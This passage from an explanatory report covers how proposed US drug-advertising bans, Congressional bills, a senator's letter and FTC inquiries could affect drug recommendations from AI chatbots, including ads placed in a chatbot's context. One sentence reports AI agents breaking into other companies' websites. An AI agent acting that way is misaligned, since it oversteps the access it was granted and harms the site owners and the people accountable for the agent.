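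Public Citizen replies that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, and that drug advertising to the public is misleading by nature. It adds that patients can now find official drug information online, which few could in 1997. The Supreme Court may be hard to persuade. In 2002 it struck down a federal ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients, because the government had not shown that milder measures would fail.

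A ban would keep manufacturers' advertisements out of American patients' conversations with chatbots. It would not change what a model learned from decades of earlier marketing, and as proposed, it would still let manufacturers advertise to doctors.

#### Congress and the FTC

Several bills would change the rules on drug advertising or chatbots, but the two described here would affect a chatbot's drug recommendations only indirectly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ilhan Omar have introduced legislation to ban drug advertising in every medium. A narrower bill from February 2025, S. 652, would let the FDA fine social media influencers and health-care providers for false or misleading statements about drugs, as Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Advertisements* (2025) explains. A chatbot company is neither an influencer nor a provider in the ordinary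 sense, but the bill would extend responsibility beyond drug companies to others who promote a drug, and Congress could extend it to AI in the same way.

*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would ban the sale of health data that people enter into AI systems. The bill could make advertisements harder to target, but it would not stop an advertisement already in the AI's context from influencing an answer.

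The most direct inquiry came from Senator Edward Markey. On 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its advertising plans, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. He asked how they would protect users from manipulation if they put advertising in their chatbots, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Companies don't have to answer a senator's letter, though it can embarrass them.

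The FTC can demand answers from companies, but its recent work on AI has concentrated on subjects other than drug advertising. In July it asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI systems that answer questions, and PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes political bias as the concern. In September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) connects the investigation with AI agents that had broken into other companies' websites, and doesn't mention advertising.

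State legislatures may move faster than Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by state legislators in 2026. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
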